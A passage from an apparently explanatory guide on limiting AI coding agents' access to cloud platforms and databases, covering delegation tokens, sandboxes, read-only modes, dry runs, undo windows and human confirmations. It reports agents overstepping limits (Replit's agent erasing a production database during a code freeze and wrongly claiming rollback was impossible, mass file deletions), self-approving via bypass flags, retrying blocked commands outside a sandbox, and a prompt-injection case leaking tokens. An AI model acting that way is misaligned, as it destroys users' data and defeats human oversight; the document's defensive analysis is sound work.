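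NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten tenets. It plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST invites comments on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) A platform can use the tenets as a checklist, but they do not specify a token format.

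The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth, is responsible for token formats. Its relevant work is mostly in Internet-Drafts, working documents that may change or lapse. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists drafts on agents that act for users, on carrying an identity from one organisation's systems to another's, and on describing agents in company directories. NIST's August post also mentioned Transaction Tokens, which carry details of the original authorisation through a series of calls. MCP requires OAuth 2.1, but its own list of standards shows that version as a draft.

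*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) describes a "standard extension" with agent identities and delegation chains. It is one author's proposal and is less settled than its title may make it look. The safest choice for a platform today is to use the established parts of OAuth, record the agent and the person in separate fields, and expect the format to change.

### When an agent starts other agents

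Suppose Ana's repair agent starts a second agent to read the logs and a third to test a fix. If both reuse its token, the platform's log attributes all their actions to the repair agent, and the log reader can restart services, which it doesn't need to do. It would be better to give each new agent its own token, with no more authority than its parent has and preferably much less. If Ana then revokes the repair agent's access, all three agents should stop.

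The Token Exchange extension can record such a chain by nesting one actor inside another. Under its rules, services decide on access from the current actor and the subject only. Earlier actors are recorded for information, which is useful in an investigation. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain verify the authority back to the person who first granted it. AIMS, an IETF draft that might help, was still at an early stage in April.

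South and colleagues suggest that each agent should state its limits to the next, which replies with a precise interpretation of them. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it interprets the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that interpretation. This produces a useful record, especially when agents from two companies have to cooperate. But if only the accounting agent enforces the limit, the user has to trust it to do so, so the database should check the limit as well.

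Within one company, a single authorisation server can issue every token and record the whole chain of delegation. When agents work across companies, a service may have to trust a claim about a person it has never dealt with, made by an agent it did not authorise. Until services can verify such claims, a platform has good reason to limit outside sub-agents to low-risk actions or require each one to get the person's consent directly.

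### When an agent does not identify itself

An agent in a web browser can use a site through its owner's logged-in session. Its requests come from the owner's account and what looks like her browser, and the agent doesn't have to identify itself. This is the first identity model again, except that here the site belongs to a company that may not want any agents there.

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a person using Google Chrome and of continuing after Amazon had told it to stop. It argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision about whether to admit them, and that covert agents put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that Comet acts only on the customer's instructions and so has the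 customer's permissions. It accused Amazon of bullying a competitor to keep showing shoppers advertisements.

In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court paused the injunction later that month, and neither order was a final ruling on the case.

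*Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, warns developers that some platforms may challenge an agent's access even when the account holder has authorised it. It advises them to make agents identify themselves and obey a site's published rules for automated visitors, and to seek the platform's agreement.

Amazon is right that agents should identify themselves, because a store cannot properly investigate a fraudulent order if the agent was disguised as the customer. Perplexity has a point that identification could limit customers' choice, since a store that can recognise every agent can also block the ones that compare its prices with a rival's. Developers who expect a site to block their agent have a reason to disguise it, even if a better ID format is available.

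Sites have few reliable ways to detect agents that don't identify themselves. Chan and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs unreliable, though a site could restrict visitors who act faster than people. They prefer to encourage agents to provide an ID by offering them a separate channel with higher rate limits or a simpler interface in return. South and colleagues likewise suggest that a site's rules for automated visitors could direct agents to an interface where they present their credentials. They consider a name in the browser's identification text insufficient because the site cannot verify it.

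Such a bargain should be easier to strike for platforms that host code and databases than for a shop. Vercel and Netlify already compete for agents' work, so an agent loses little by identifying itself to them, and it may gain an interface that is less likely to break.

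## Limiting what an agent can reach

A delegation token can show who sent an agent, but the harm the agent can do by mistake depends on what it can reach. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) takes this rule from the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who formulated it in 1975.

Even fixed scripts often get more access than they need, though an engineer can read their needs from the code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites research in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated scripts, had excess privileges. An agent has no fixed steps that show what access it needs, and it may have no developer to write its access policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that there is often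 only a user, who describes the task in plain language and may know nothing about security.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older, broad type of token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would cover that, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after may involve another repository. A user who doesn't want to change tokens all day will choose the broad one.

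Choosing the right tools is only part of limiting an agent's access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to each call and its arguments, to the data returned, and to any authority the agent passes to a sub-agent. Permission to query a customer database should specify which customers the agent can look up and whether the results may include their addresses.

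### Letting a model choose the permissions

South and colleagues' proposal depends on how well a model can turn a task description into exact permissions. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with 120 realistic terminal tasks. Each model saw the instruction and the environment, then wrote a policy for which files the agent could read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct permissions, and programs checked whether the task still worked and whether an attack succeeded.

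Frontier models often left out permissions that the work required while granting others that were unnecessary or exposed sensitive files. Developers can't correct both mistakes just by making a model more or less cautious. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Results improved when the model first simulated the task to list everything it might need and then audited each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict and made attacks less successful against every model tested.

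*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how accurately models choose the permissions an agent needs for office tasks at an invented company. Each of the 600 tasks is labelled with the minimum it needs from a list of 15 permissions. On 100 test tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 11%. A far smaller model, which Noyan trained on the other 500 tasks, had rates of 23% and 21%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both criteria at any setting.

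Even so, choosing permissions by task removed much more access than choosing them by job role. Role limits removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions that unrestricted access would have given, and adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. The higher figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it includes permissions that the model was wrong to remove.

Agents also tend to use more power than they need when they have a choice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Parkinson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a weaker and a stronger tool, either of which could do the job. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose the stronger tool more than 30% of the time. Training can reduce this a little. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid using excess authority, which reduced such use by 6.99 percentage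 points in a 400-task study. They conclude that such training does not replace permission gates and sandboxes.

A model can therefore save people time by drafting a permission list, but a person or a fixed rule should set the outer limit.

### Narrow tokens that expire

Narrowing a token's scope blocks requests outside the task, and shortening its lifetime limits later misuse if it is stolen or forgotten. Neither helps if the agent can read a stronger token, as it could at PocketOS, so teams also have to keep tokens out of files the agent can read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation, which also makes secrets less likely to leak through logs.

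An agent may misuse credentials left among working files, or delete them while tidying up. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a folder of five files and a casual request to clean it up. A cautious agent deletes the two files that are obviously rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a way for a command to use a token without having access to its value. The command gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real token on requests to approved hosts. The command cannot print the real token or send it to an unapproved host, but it can still do anything the token permits. If PocketOS had masked its token and approved requests to Railway's API, the agent's request would still have deleted the volume.

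### Sandboxes for files and the network

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two parts, a file boundary that stops an agent from altering system files or somebody else's project, and a network boundary that stops it from contacting unapproved servers. Both are needed because an agent with unrestricted network access could send private files anywhere, and one with unrestricted file access could edit the settings that confine it.

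Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can still read almost every file on the computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks particular paths. The list of permitted internet domains starts empty, so a command that needs an unlisted domain normally has to wait for approval.

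The boundary has several gaps that a user might not expect:

- It covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own file tools follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the same machine run with the user's full access.
- It does not work on native Windows, where Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.
- If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen otherwise.
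- If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier has to approve the retry, or it goes ahead without approval.

Companies can change the last two behaviours for all their developers. A user can also run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or a virtual machine, which puts the file tools and MCP servers behind the same boundary.

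OpenAI's Codex is more restricted by default. According to *Agent approvals & security*, a local Codex agent runs in a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace, and network access is off until the user enables it. For its own staff, OpenAI permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes and, according to *Running Codex safely*, requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex has the better default because developers get a sandbox even if they never read the documentation.

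Sandboxing can also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84%. This is plausible, since Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking about each one. But the figure comes from Anthropic's internal use, and it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

A network boundary also gives only coarse control over what an agent does on a cloud platform. Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname and, by default, doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted requests. So if staging and production share an API address, the proxy cannot distinguish a request to restart a staging server from one to delete a production database. Sandboxes can also fail because of a software flaw or misconfiguration.

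### The reported loss of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files. The news coverage relies on that one post, which has since disappeared from the site, so the numbers are the developer's own, and he reconstructed the cause himself.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a user who asked an agent for eleven repairs to software that analysed stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the user's live files.

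The agent wrote its own cleanup script because the existing one could not refresh the copy, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. In 103 seconds, the new script deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the test copy. The agent had apparently anticipated the danger but got the safeguard wrong. TechRadar says the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says it looked for symbolic links, which are similar pointers but not the same as junctions.

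The script also destroyed the history in the project's local git repository, and the developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly. Claude Code's undo feature would not have helped, because it doesn't cover files deleted by shell commands, as Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* noted.

Claude Code's sandbox would have been unavailable if he ran the program directly on Windows. On a system that supports it, the sandbox would have protected the live files only if they were outside the working directory. Inside that directory it protects just a few sensitive files, so it would have allowed the deletion of the live files and most of the git history.

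In another case, the sandbox's normal limits would probably have prevented most of the damage by allowing writes only to a project folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Claude tested a script for Sebastien Guillemot that was supposed to refuse dangerous deletions. The script correctly identified his home directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and so deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data.

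Anyone running an agent on a personal machine needs a sandbox to protect everything outside the project and a backup of the project on another machine.

### Separate production and staging

The developer's test copy was supposed to be separate from his live files, but the junctions connected them. The same thing happens in the cloud when a staging server holds the password to the production database. To separate staging from production properly, a company needs different databases and credentials, and must store the production credentials where staging work cannot reach them.

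In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, an online service whose agent builds and hosts software. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the production database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and the rollback worked.

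Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that this "should never be possible" and announced the automatic separation of development and production databases, with staging environments to follow. With separate databases, an agent that makes the same mistake during development destroys only test data. This protects production data much better than the code freeze, which was only an instruction to the model. It does not protect customers from a bad change that the developer later publishes, so somebody still has to review changes before they go live.

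### Permissions for a staging repair

Suppose Ana asks her agent to fix a failing staging deployment. Her company could set these permissions:

| Permission | When the agent gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read staging logs and deployment status | At the start | It needs them to find the fault |
| Read the repository and write to a new branch | At the start | The fix may be in the code, and a person can review the branch |
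| Deploy to staging | At the start | It has to test the fix |
| Change one named staging setting | On request | It needs this only if the logs point to that setting |
| Read passwords and other secret values | Not for this task | It can see that a setting exists without seeing its value |
| Edit the deployment pipeline | Not for this task | The pipeline also controls releases to production |
| Delete databases or volumes | Not for this task | It can test against a new temporary database |
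| Reach anything in production | Not for this task | The fault is in staging |

The agent reads the logs and finds that the application is using an outdated database password. It tries to change the setting, and the platform refuses with an error that names the missing permission. The harness shows Ana a request to update `DB_PASSWORD` in staging, with the relevant log line. If she approves, the agent gets a separate token that covers only this change and expires in ten minutes. A secrets service fills in the password, so the agent never sees it. If the agent asks to delete db-4821 instead, Ana cannot approve it from the same screen, because her company has ruled out deletion for this type of task.

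Parkinson and colleagues propose a more formal version, in which an agent has a small set of baseline permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. Each borrowed permission expires and uses up part of a budget, at a rate weighted by how powerful the permission is. For example, reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9.

The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside world. If the agent's session already has a fraction *φ* of the combination, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − *φ*). In this example, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. The agent sees these prices and can choose a cheaper route or return permissions it no longer needs. Whether models would economise is an open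 question that the paper doesn't test, but the refusal works even if they don't.

Ana's table has a weakness, because an agent that can deploy code to staging can run that code with the staging application's access. It could deploy a program that empties the staging database, even though the platform would refuse its request to delete that database. Ana's company therefore has to treat the staging data as disposable and keep production credentials out of the application's settings.

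### The cost of tight limits

Some developers will say that an agent with so few permissions is useless, or that people will switch the limits off. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the first problem by running 12 coding agents on 89 terminal tasks, with and without restrictions. The strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections only to listed hosts. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs per task rose by 16% to 167%.

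These substantial losses may not be typical. The policy made seven of the tasks impossible, which could explain up to eight points of any agent's decline. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions, which appeared to them as ordinary errors. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and few agents gave up early. Telling an agent at the start what it cannot do might reduce wasted effort, though the study didn't test this.

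Davidovich and colleagues also tested two of the agents with only the administrator rights removed. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, lost 15.3 points from that change alone and 18.0 under the full policy. Grok 4.5, in its own harness, lost 9.0 points from that change alone and 7.1 under the full policy. Small differences are unreliable with three attempts per task, but the file and network limits seem to have added little to either agent's loss. A team could probably avoid some of the loss by installing the software a project needs before the agent starts.

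People who face constant permission requests also tend to loosen the rules. Administrators can lock Claude Code's sandbox settings, but a badly chosen limit will still annoy people. It is better to record what agents ask for and add the frequent, harmless requests to their starting permissions. Parkinson and colleagues include this in their design, with the owner approving each change. Most of the loosening can happen in staging, where a mistake can be fixed by rebuilding, while production stays closed.

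## Safe defaults and reversible actions

Ana's company decided in advance what her agent could do during the staging repair. But nobody can anticipate every request, so a platform also needs defaults, which apply when nobody has made a choice. If Ana connects an agent to a database without changing the access setting, the agent gets the access the platform chose, as it would for any other user who left the setting alone.

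Some defaults exist for safety and limit what can go wrong, for instance by starting an agent with read-only access or no network connection. Others exist for convenience and fill in a value, such as the size of a new server, to save the caller work.

In *Designing APIs for Agents* (2026), Freestyle, a company that rents out virtual machines, argues against convenience defaults. Such defaults suit a person who wants working code in fifty lines without learning about thirty optional fields. An agent can read all the documentation, so Freestyle wants it to fill in every field, which lets a reviewer see from the code what each request will do. One example it criticizes is a competitor's function for running code, in which the programming language is an optional setting. Freestyle bases its argument on experience rather than measurements; it dropped a set of helper packages after agents kept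 misusing them.

The argument is plausible for values in a request, but it doesn't justify removing safety defaults. An agent that fills in every field can also fill in `read_only: false` or `force: true` if the task seems to need it. Limits on the agent therefore have to be set where the request can't change them, such as in the token or in connection settings that a person controls. Freestyle's rule can even make deletion safer, because it would have required the PocketOS agent to name an environment along with the volume ID.

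### Read-only access

Database companies disagree about whether agents should start with read-only access. Cockroach Labs turns it on by default in its managed MCP server and asks for consent before an agent can write. MongoDB leaves it off and advises customers to turn it on. Supabase's plain MCP server address gives an agent write access to every project in the account, while the address from its dashboard comes with the recommended restrictions filled in. Cockroach Labs has the best default of the three, because it protects people who never read the security advice.

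"Read-only" modes also differ in what they block. Supabase runs the agent's SQL (the language of database commands) as a database user without permission to write, so the database rejects any deletion. Neon's read-only mode was weaker, at least in the copy of its instructions that the MCP directory Glama stored in February 2026. It removed some tools from the agent's list but kept `run_sql`, which could still run any command, including a deletion. Neon told customers who wanted real protection to use a restricted database role, and MongoDB recommends combining its read-only mode with a read-only database user. A team can check which kind it has by asking the agent to delete a row from a test table.

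Even with properly enforced read-only access, an agent may draw a dangerous conclusion from data it can only partly see. Some databases hide certain rows from certain users, so a count can return zero for a table full of orders. An agent might then recommend dropping the table. PlanetScale, a database host, adds a warning to such results that names the tables where rows may be hidden.

The other weakness is that the agent can still read secrets. Willison (2025) described how a malicious support message could get a Cursor agent to read private tokens from a Supabase database and insert them into the support thread, where the attacker would see them. Read-only mode blocks the insertion, but the agent may have another tool that can send the tokens out.

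### Dry runs and staged changes

An agent that has to change something needs other protection, such as a dry run, in which the platform reports what a request would do without doing it. A dry run of deleting db-4821 might return the name "orders-production", a size of 40 GB and a last write twelve seconds ago. Those facts enter the agent's record before it decides whether to go ahead. In a guide to API design for agents, freeCodeCamp recommends dry runs for high-impact actions such as refunds, deletions and transfers.

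Prisma, which makes software for managing databases from application code, builds something similar into version 8. According to Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, its `db update` command stops when a change would destroy data and lists the operations responsible, such as dropping a particular column. The agent can then proceed by using a flag that allows only the operations in the current plan. An older flag, `--accept-data-loss`, allowed any data loss the command caused.

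The result of a dry run can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. The platform can give each plan an identifier and reject the plan if anything relevant has changed. Prisma 8 does part of this for migrations, which are files of changes to a database's structure. Each migration records the version of the structure it starts from, and Prisma won't run it on any other. This catches a connection to the wrong database if that database has a different structure. The check doesn't cover the rows, though, so a table that was empty when the migration was planned may contain orders when the migration drops it.

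Rehearsing a change can also do damage. Older versions of Prisma planned a migration by replaying earlier ones in a disposable "shadow" database, which they wiped at the start of each run without asking. Anyone who entered a real database's address as the shadow database's address would lose its contents just by planning a migration. Madden connects this design with a case in July 2026 in which a developer found every production table empty ten minutes into an agent session, but he doesn't show that a shadow database caused it. He is promoting the version that removes the shadow database, though he is also criticising his own company's earlier product.

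Staged changes go further than a dry run. The agent makes the change on a copy, someone inspects the result, and the platform applies it to production. In an example from Neon, a user asks for a new column, and the agent calls a tool that adds it on a temporary branch. The agent then checks the table there and asks the user whether to commit the change to production. When the user agrees, the agent calls a second tool to commit it.

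Neon's *Branch your backend* explains that copies are practical even for large databases. A new copy, called a branch, shares its parent's data and stores only the pages that change, so creating one takes seconds regardless of the database's size. Neon suggests creating a branch for each agent task and deleting it when the task ends.

Replit, whose agent erased Jason Lemkin's production data in 2025, now combines several of these protections. Its agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a replica, a copy that lags slightly behind the original. When the developer publishes an update, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the developer try the application on a migrated copy of the production database, and applies the changes after the developer approves them. One default still looks wrong, because Replit drops a renamed column's data if the developer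 doesn't confirm the rename when asked. Stopping the update would be safer.

A branch, or copy, of the database doesn't isolate the application from outside services. If an application on a branch holds the production key for an email service, its test messages will reach real customers. The branch also contains those customers' data, so the agent's access to it still needs limits.

### Soft delete and protected backups

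A soft delete hides data immediately but keeps it for a waiting period. Programmers often implement this by adding a `deleted_at` column to their tables and making every query skip rows with a date in that column. A hosting platform can do it for a whole database by cutting off access and keeping the disk. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, and the customer can recover it in that time by contacting support. Railway has applied its 48-hour deletion delay to API requests since the PocketOS deletion.

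A delay before permanent deletion doesn't protect data if the agent can end it early. An agent told to free up storage might notice that a deleted database still takes up space, then find and run a command that purges it. A token that can start a deletion should therefore not be able to finish it early.

Backups need the same separation. Madden lists an incident in which an agent deleted a database on Amazon's hosting service together with its snapshots, the saved copies meant for recovery. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot use its token to delete the backup, overwrite it or shorten the time the platform keeps it. The simplest arrangement is to keep backups in a separate account whose credentials are not stored on any machine where agents work.

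An agent that can restore a production database needs as much supervision as one that can delete it, because restoring a backup normally overwrites whatever customers have entered since. The restore may also be incomplete. When a Neon customer restores a branch, Neon rolls back the database and user accounts but not stored files or deployed functions, so a restored table of invoices could point to PDF files that the agent has deleted.

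### Repeated requests and spending

Some mistakes come from repeating a correct action. Suppose an agent creates an invoice, but the connection fails before the response arrives. The request times out, the agent tries again, and the customer gets two invoices.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique string that the caller attaches to a request, and it makes a repeated request take effect once:

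1. The agent's harness sends `POST /v1/invoices` with the key `7b3c`.
2. The platform creates the invoice and stores the key with the result.
3. If the same request arrives again with the same key, the platform returns the stored result and creates nothing.
4. If a different request arrives with that key, the platform rejects it. In freeCodeCamp's example, the error explains that the body of the request doesn't match the first one.

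Idempotency keys don't prevent duplicates if the model invents a new key for every attempt, so the harness should create one key for each intended action and reuse it. An agent may also reword the invoice before retrying, get an error because the request no longer matches the key, and switch to a new key. freeCodeCamp advises letting callers look up a record by their own reference, so the agent can check whether the invoice exists before it sends anything.

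For deletions, identifying the exact target matters more than including an idempotency key. A request to delete backup 17 removes only that backup, even if it is sent five times, while five requests to delete the oldest backup remove five backups.

Spending limits cap the loss from an agent that keeps buying. Since April 2026, agents have been able to open accounts, register domains and start paid subscriptions at Cloudflare (2026) through a protocol it designed with the payments company Stripe. Stripe limits an agent to $100 a month with any one provider unless the user raises the limit, and the agent never receives the card number. The limit is a good default because a third party enforces it, though an agent that signs up with ten providers could still spend $1,000 a month. Prisma, which sells databases through the same system, checks a plan's price against the limit before an upgrade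 and counts later usage charges towards the same limit. Without the second rule, usage charges on a cheap plan could still add up to a large bill.

Limits on spending or on the number of requests do little to prevent a single harmful action. Deleting a database costs nothing, and the PocketOS agent needed only one request, so a limit of ten deletions an hour would not have stopped it. A spending limit can also cause an outage if it cuts off a service that customers are using, so the platform should warn the owner well before the agent reaches the limit.

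### How long an undo window should last

A simple formula helps in choosing the length of a soft delete:

expected loss = chance of a wrong deletion × chance it goes unnoticed within the window × value of the data

In a hypothetical example, one deletion in 1,000 hits the wrong database, the data in it is worth $200,000, and keeping a deleted database costs 50 cents a day. Without a recovery window, nobody can reverse the mistake, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $200,000, or $200 per deletion.

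| Undo window | Chance nobody notices in time | Expected loss per deletion | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| 48 hours | 20% | $40 | $1 | $41 |
| 7 days | 5% | $10 | $3.50 | $13.50 |
| 30 days | 2% | $4 | $15 | $19 |

On these figures, seven days is the cheapest choice, but most of the benefit comes from having any window at all. The best length depends heavily on how soon someone would notice the loss. Staff notice the loss of a busy production database within minutes. If they open an archive of old accounts on one random day a year, they have only about a 2% chance of noticing its deletion within a week, so a seven-day window reduces the expected loss only from $200 to $196. Archives need a much longer window or a backup elsewhere.

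The formula also holds only if recovery always works. Suppose one attempt in ten fails. With a seven-day window, the company loses the data in the 5% of cases that nobody notices in time and in a tenth of the other 95%, or 14.5% in all. The expected loss rises from $10 to $29. Extending the window to 30 days would reduce it to about $24, and halving the failure rate instead would reduce it to $19.50. The company would therefore gain more from practising recovery than from extending the window.

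Some losses don't fit the formula. Restoring a database does not retrieve data that an agent has sent to a stranger, or a payment or email that has gone out. It doesn't undo the interruption either, which for PocketOS's customers meant a Saturday morning without booking records. An average also doesn't show that a loss a large company can absorb could close a small one, so a small company has good reason to pay for more protection than the table suggests.

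### Confirmations that only a person can give

A common objection to the kind of confirmation Crane wanted from Railway is that APIs are meant for programs to call each other, so there is no person to ask.

A platform can accept a deletion request without carrying it out immediately. APIs already handle slow work by accepting a request, returning a job number and reporting the result later, and deletions could work the same way. The platform would reply that the deletion of db-4821 is awaiting approval and ask Ana to approve it on her phone, much as Auth0 recommends for risky actions. If she did nothing, the request would lapse after a day. To keep nightly clean-up scripts running, Ana's company could approve a rule in advance that lets the scripts delete temporary databases they created.

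A second objection is that an agent would confirm its own mistake, and this is true of many existing confirmations. Madden points out that when a warning blocks an automated run, the error message often includes the flag that bypasses the warning, and an agent trying to complete a task will tend to use it.

In August 2025, Prisma announced that its command-line tool would detect popular coding agents and require explicit confirmation before resetting a database (Burk, 2025, *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*). According to Prisma, the tool instructs the agent to stop, explain the danger and get the user's consent. The agent then passes that consent back in an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read. However, an agent could set the variable without asking the user.

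| Confirmation | What the platform receives | Can the agent give it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A `--force` flag | An extra word in the command | Yes |
| Prisma's consent variable | Text that the agent supplies | Yes |
| Supabase's `confirm_cost` tool, meant to confirm that the user understands a charge | A tool call from the agent | Yes |
| A prompt that the harness shows to the user | The user's answer, by way of the harness | No, if the harness supports such prompts and enforces them |
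| Approval on the owner's phone | An answer from a device registered to the owner | No, unless the agent can use that device |

Prompts in the harness also have gaps, as Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* shows. An administrator can require confirmation for chosen tools on Couchbase's MCP server, which then asks the user's program to show a prompt. If that program doesn't support prompts, the tool runs without confirmation. The requirement also applies to the tool rather than the action, so a prompt set for `delete_document_by_id` doesn't appear when the agent deletes the same document with a general query tool. A safer default would be to refuse the action when the user's program can't show a prompt.

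PlanetScale uses a stronger confirmation for changing an account's payment card than for changing its database tables. When an agent tries to create, alter or drop a table, the server instructs the model to ask a person for confirmation, so the safeguard depends on the model asking. To change the payment card, the agent can only get a link to a Stripe page, where a person has to enter the card details.

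A confirmation that an agent can give alone still has some use, because it puts the details of a deletion into the agent's record and gives the agent a chance to notice an error. But it doesn't show that a person agreed. To show that, the person's approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, which rules out an email link if the agent can read the owner's email. People stop reading approval requests that arrive too often, so a platform should reserve them for actions it cannot undo.

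### The case against soft deletion

In *Soft deletion probably isn't worth it* (2022), the programmer Brandur Leach argues against marking rows as deleted in a `deleted_at` column instead of removing them. Every query then has to exclude the marked rows, and a programmer who forgets may show customers data that should be gone. Soft deletion also bypasses a useful check. A database can normally block the deletion of a customer who still has invoices, but a soft-deleted customer's row is still in the table, so the database doesn't block the change and the invoices stay live.

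Leach adds that hardly anyone uses soft deletion to restore data. He had worked at three companies that had it, including Heroku and Stripe, and in more than ten years he knew of no case of anyone using it to undelete something. A former Stripe colleague later told him that it had occasionally happened there. Leach blames side effects. A deletion may also shut down servers or remove files elsewhere, and clearing the deletion date in a table doesn't bring those back.

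Leach's first two complaints are about deleted rows kept inside an application. They mostly don't apply when a host keeps a whole deleted database for a week, because no live query touches it and the links between its tables remain intact. His objection that the protection is rarely used is also weak, because it is meant for rare disasters. His experience predates coding agents, which now create most of the new databases at Neon and presumably delete many of them.

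One of his stories even supports keeping deleted data. When important Heroku customers deleted applications by accident, the staff decided against an undelete because nobody had ever done one and they didn't want to learn during an emergency. Instead, they created new applications and helped the customers copy their settings and data from the deleted ones. The soft delete had saved the data, though Heroku had no tested way to fully reverse the deletion.

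For rows, Leach proposes moving deleted data into a separate table. Ordinary queries then need no extra condition and the database's checks work again, but restoring a record takes some manual effort. Leach later reported moving all but a couple of core tables away from `deleted_at`. thoughtbot's *The hard truth about soft deletion* suggests that regular backups may be enough for people who worry about losing data. Either approach is reasonable for an application's own records, as long as the agent's token doesn't allow it to empty the separate table or delete the backups.

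### When the law requires deletion

Reversible deletion conflicts with laws that require a company to erase data. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay.

Suppose a former customer asks Ana's company to erase their records, and an agent handles the request. If the agent only hides the records, the company still holds them. If it permanently erases the records of another customer with a similar name by mistake, nobody can recover them. A reasonable compromise is to block almost all access to the records for a short, fixed period and then erase them permanently. The company should decide the length of that period with its lawyers, because a platform's default is set without regard to the company's legal duties.

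The final erasure also has to happen without relying on anyone to remember it. Leach once wrote a query to purge old soft-deleted records across 30 tables. If a colleague adds a table and forgets to update such a query, it may not fail until a year later, when the first affected records are due for erasure. With his separate table of deleted records, the purge takes a single line.

After a company erases a customer's records, last week's backup still contains them, and so may a database branch that an agent created for a test. Branches therefore need an expiry date, and the company needs a list of erased record numbers, without names, so that it can repeat the erasures after restoring a backup. Some companies instead encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once. Destroying a key is irreversible, so an agent may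 prepare the request, but a person should check whose key it is and approve the request through another channel.

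## Documentation and instructions written for agents

A safe default protects a database even from an agent that has read nothing about the platform. But tokens and defaults still leave an agent many choices, such as which of two similar tools to call or which command runs the tests, and those depend on what it has read. An agent repairing Ana's staging deployment may read four kinds of text, each at a different time:

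| Text | When the agent reads it | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Usually at the start, when the harness connects to a service | Choosing a tool and filling in its inputs |
| Context file, such as AGENTS.md | Usually at the start of a session | Following the commands and conventions of one repository |
| Reference documentation | When it fetches a page | Writing a particular request |
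| Error message | After a call fails | Correcting the call, or stopping |

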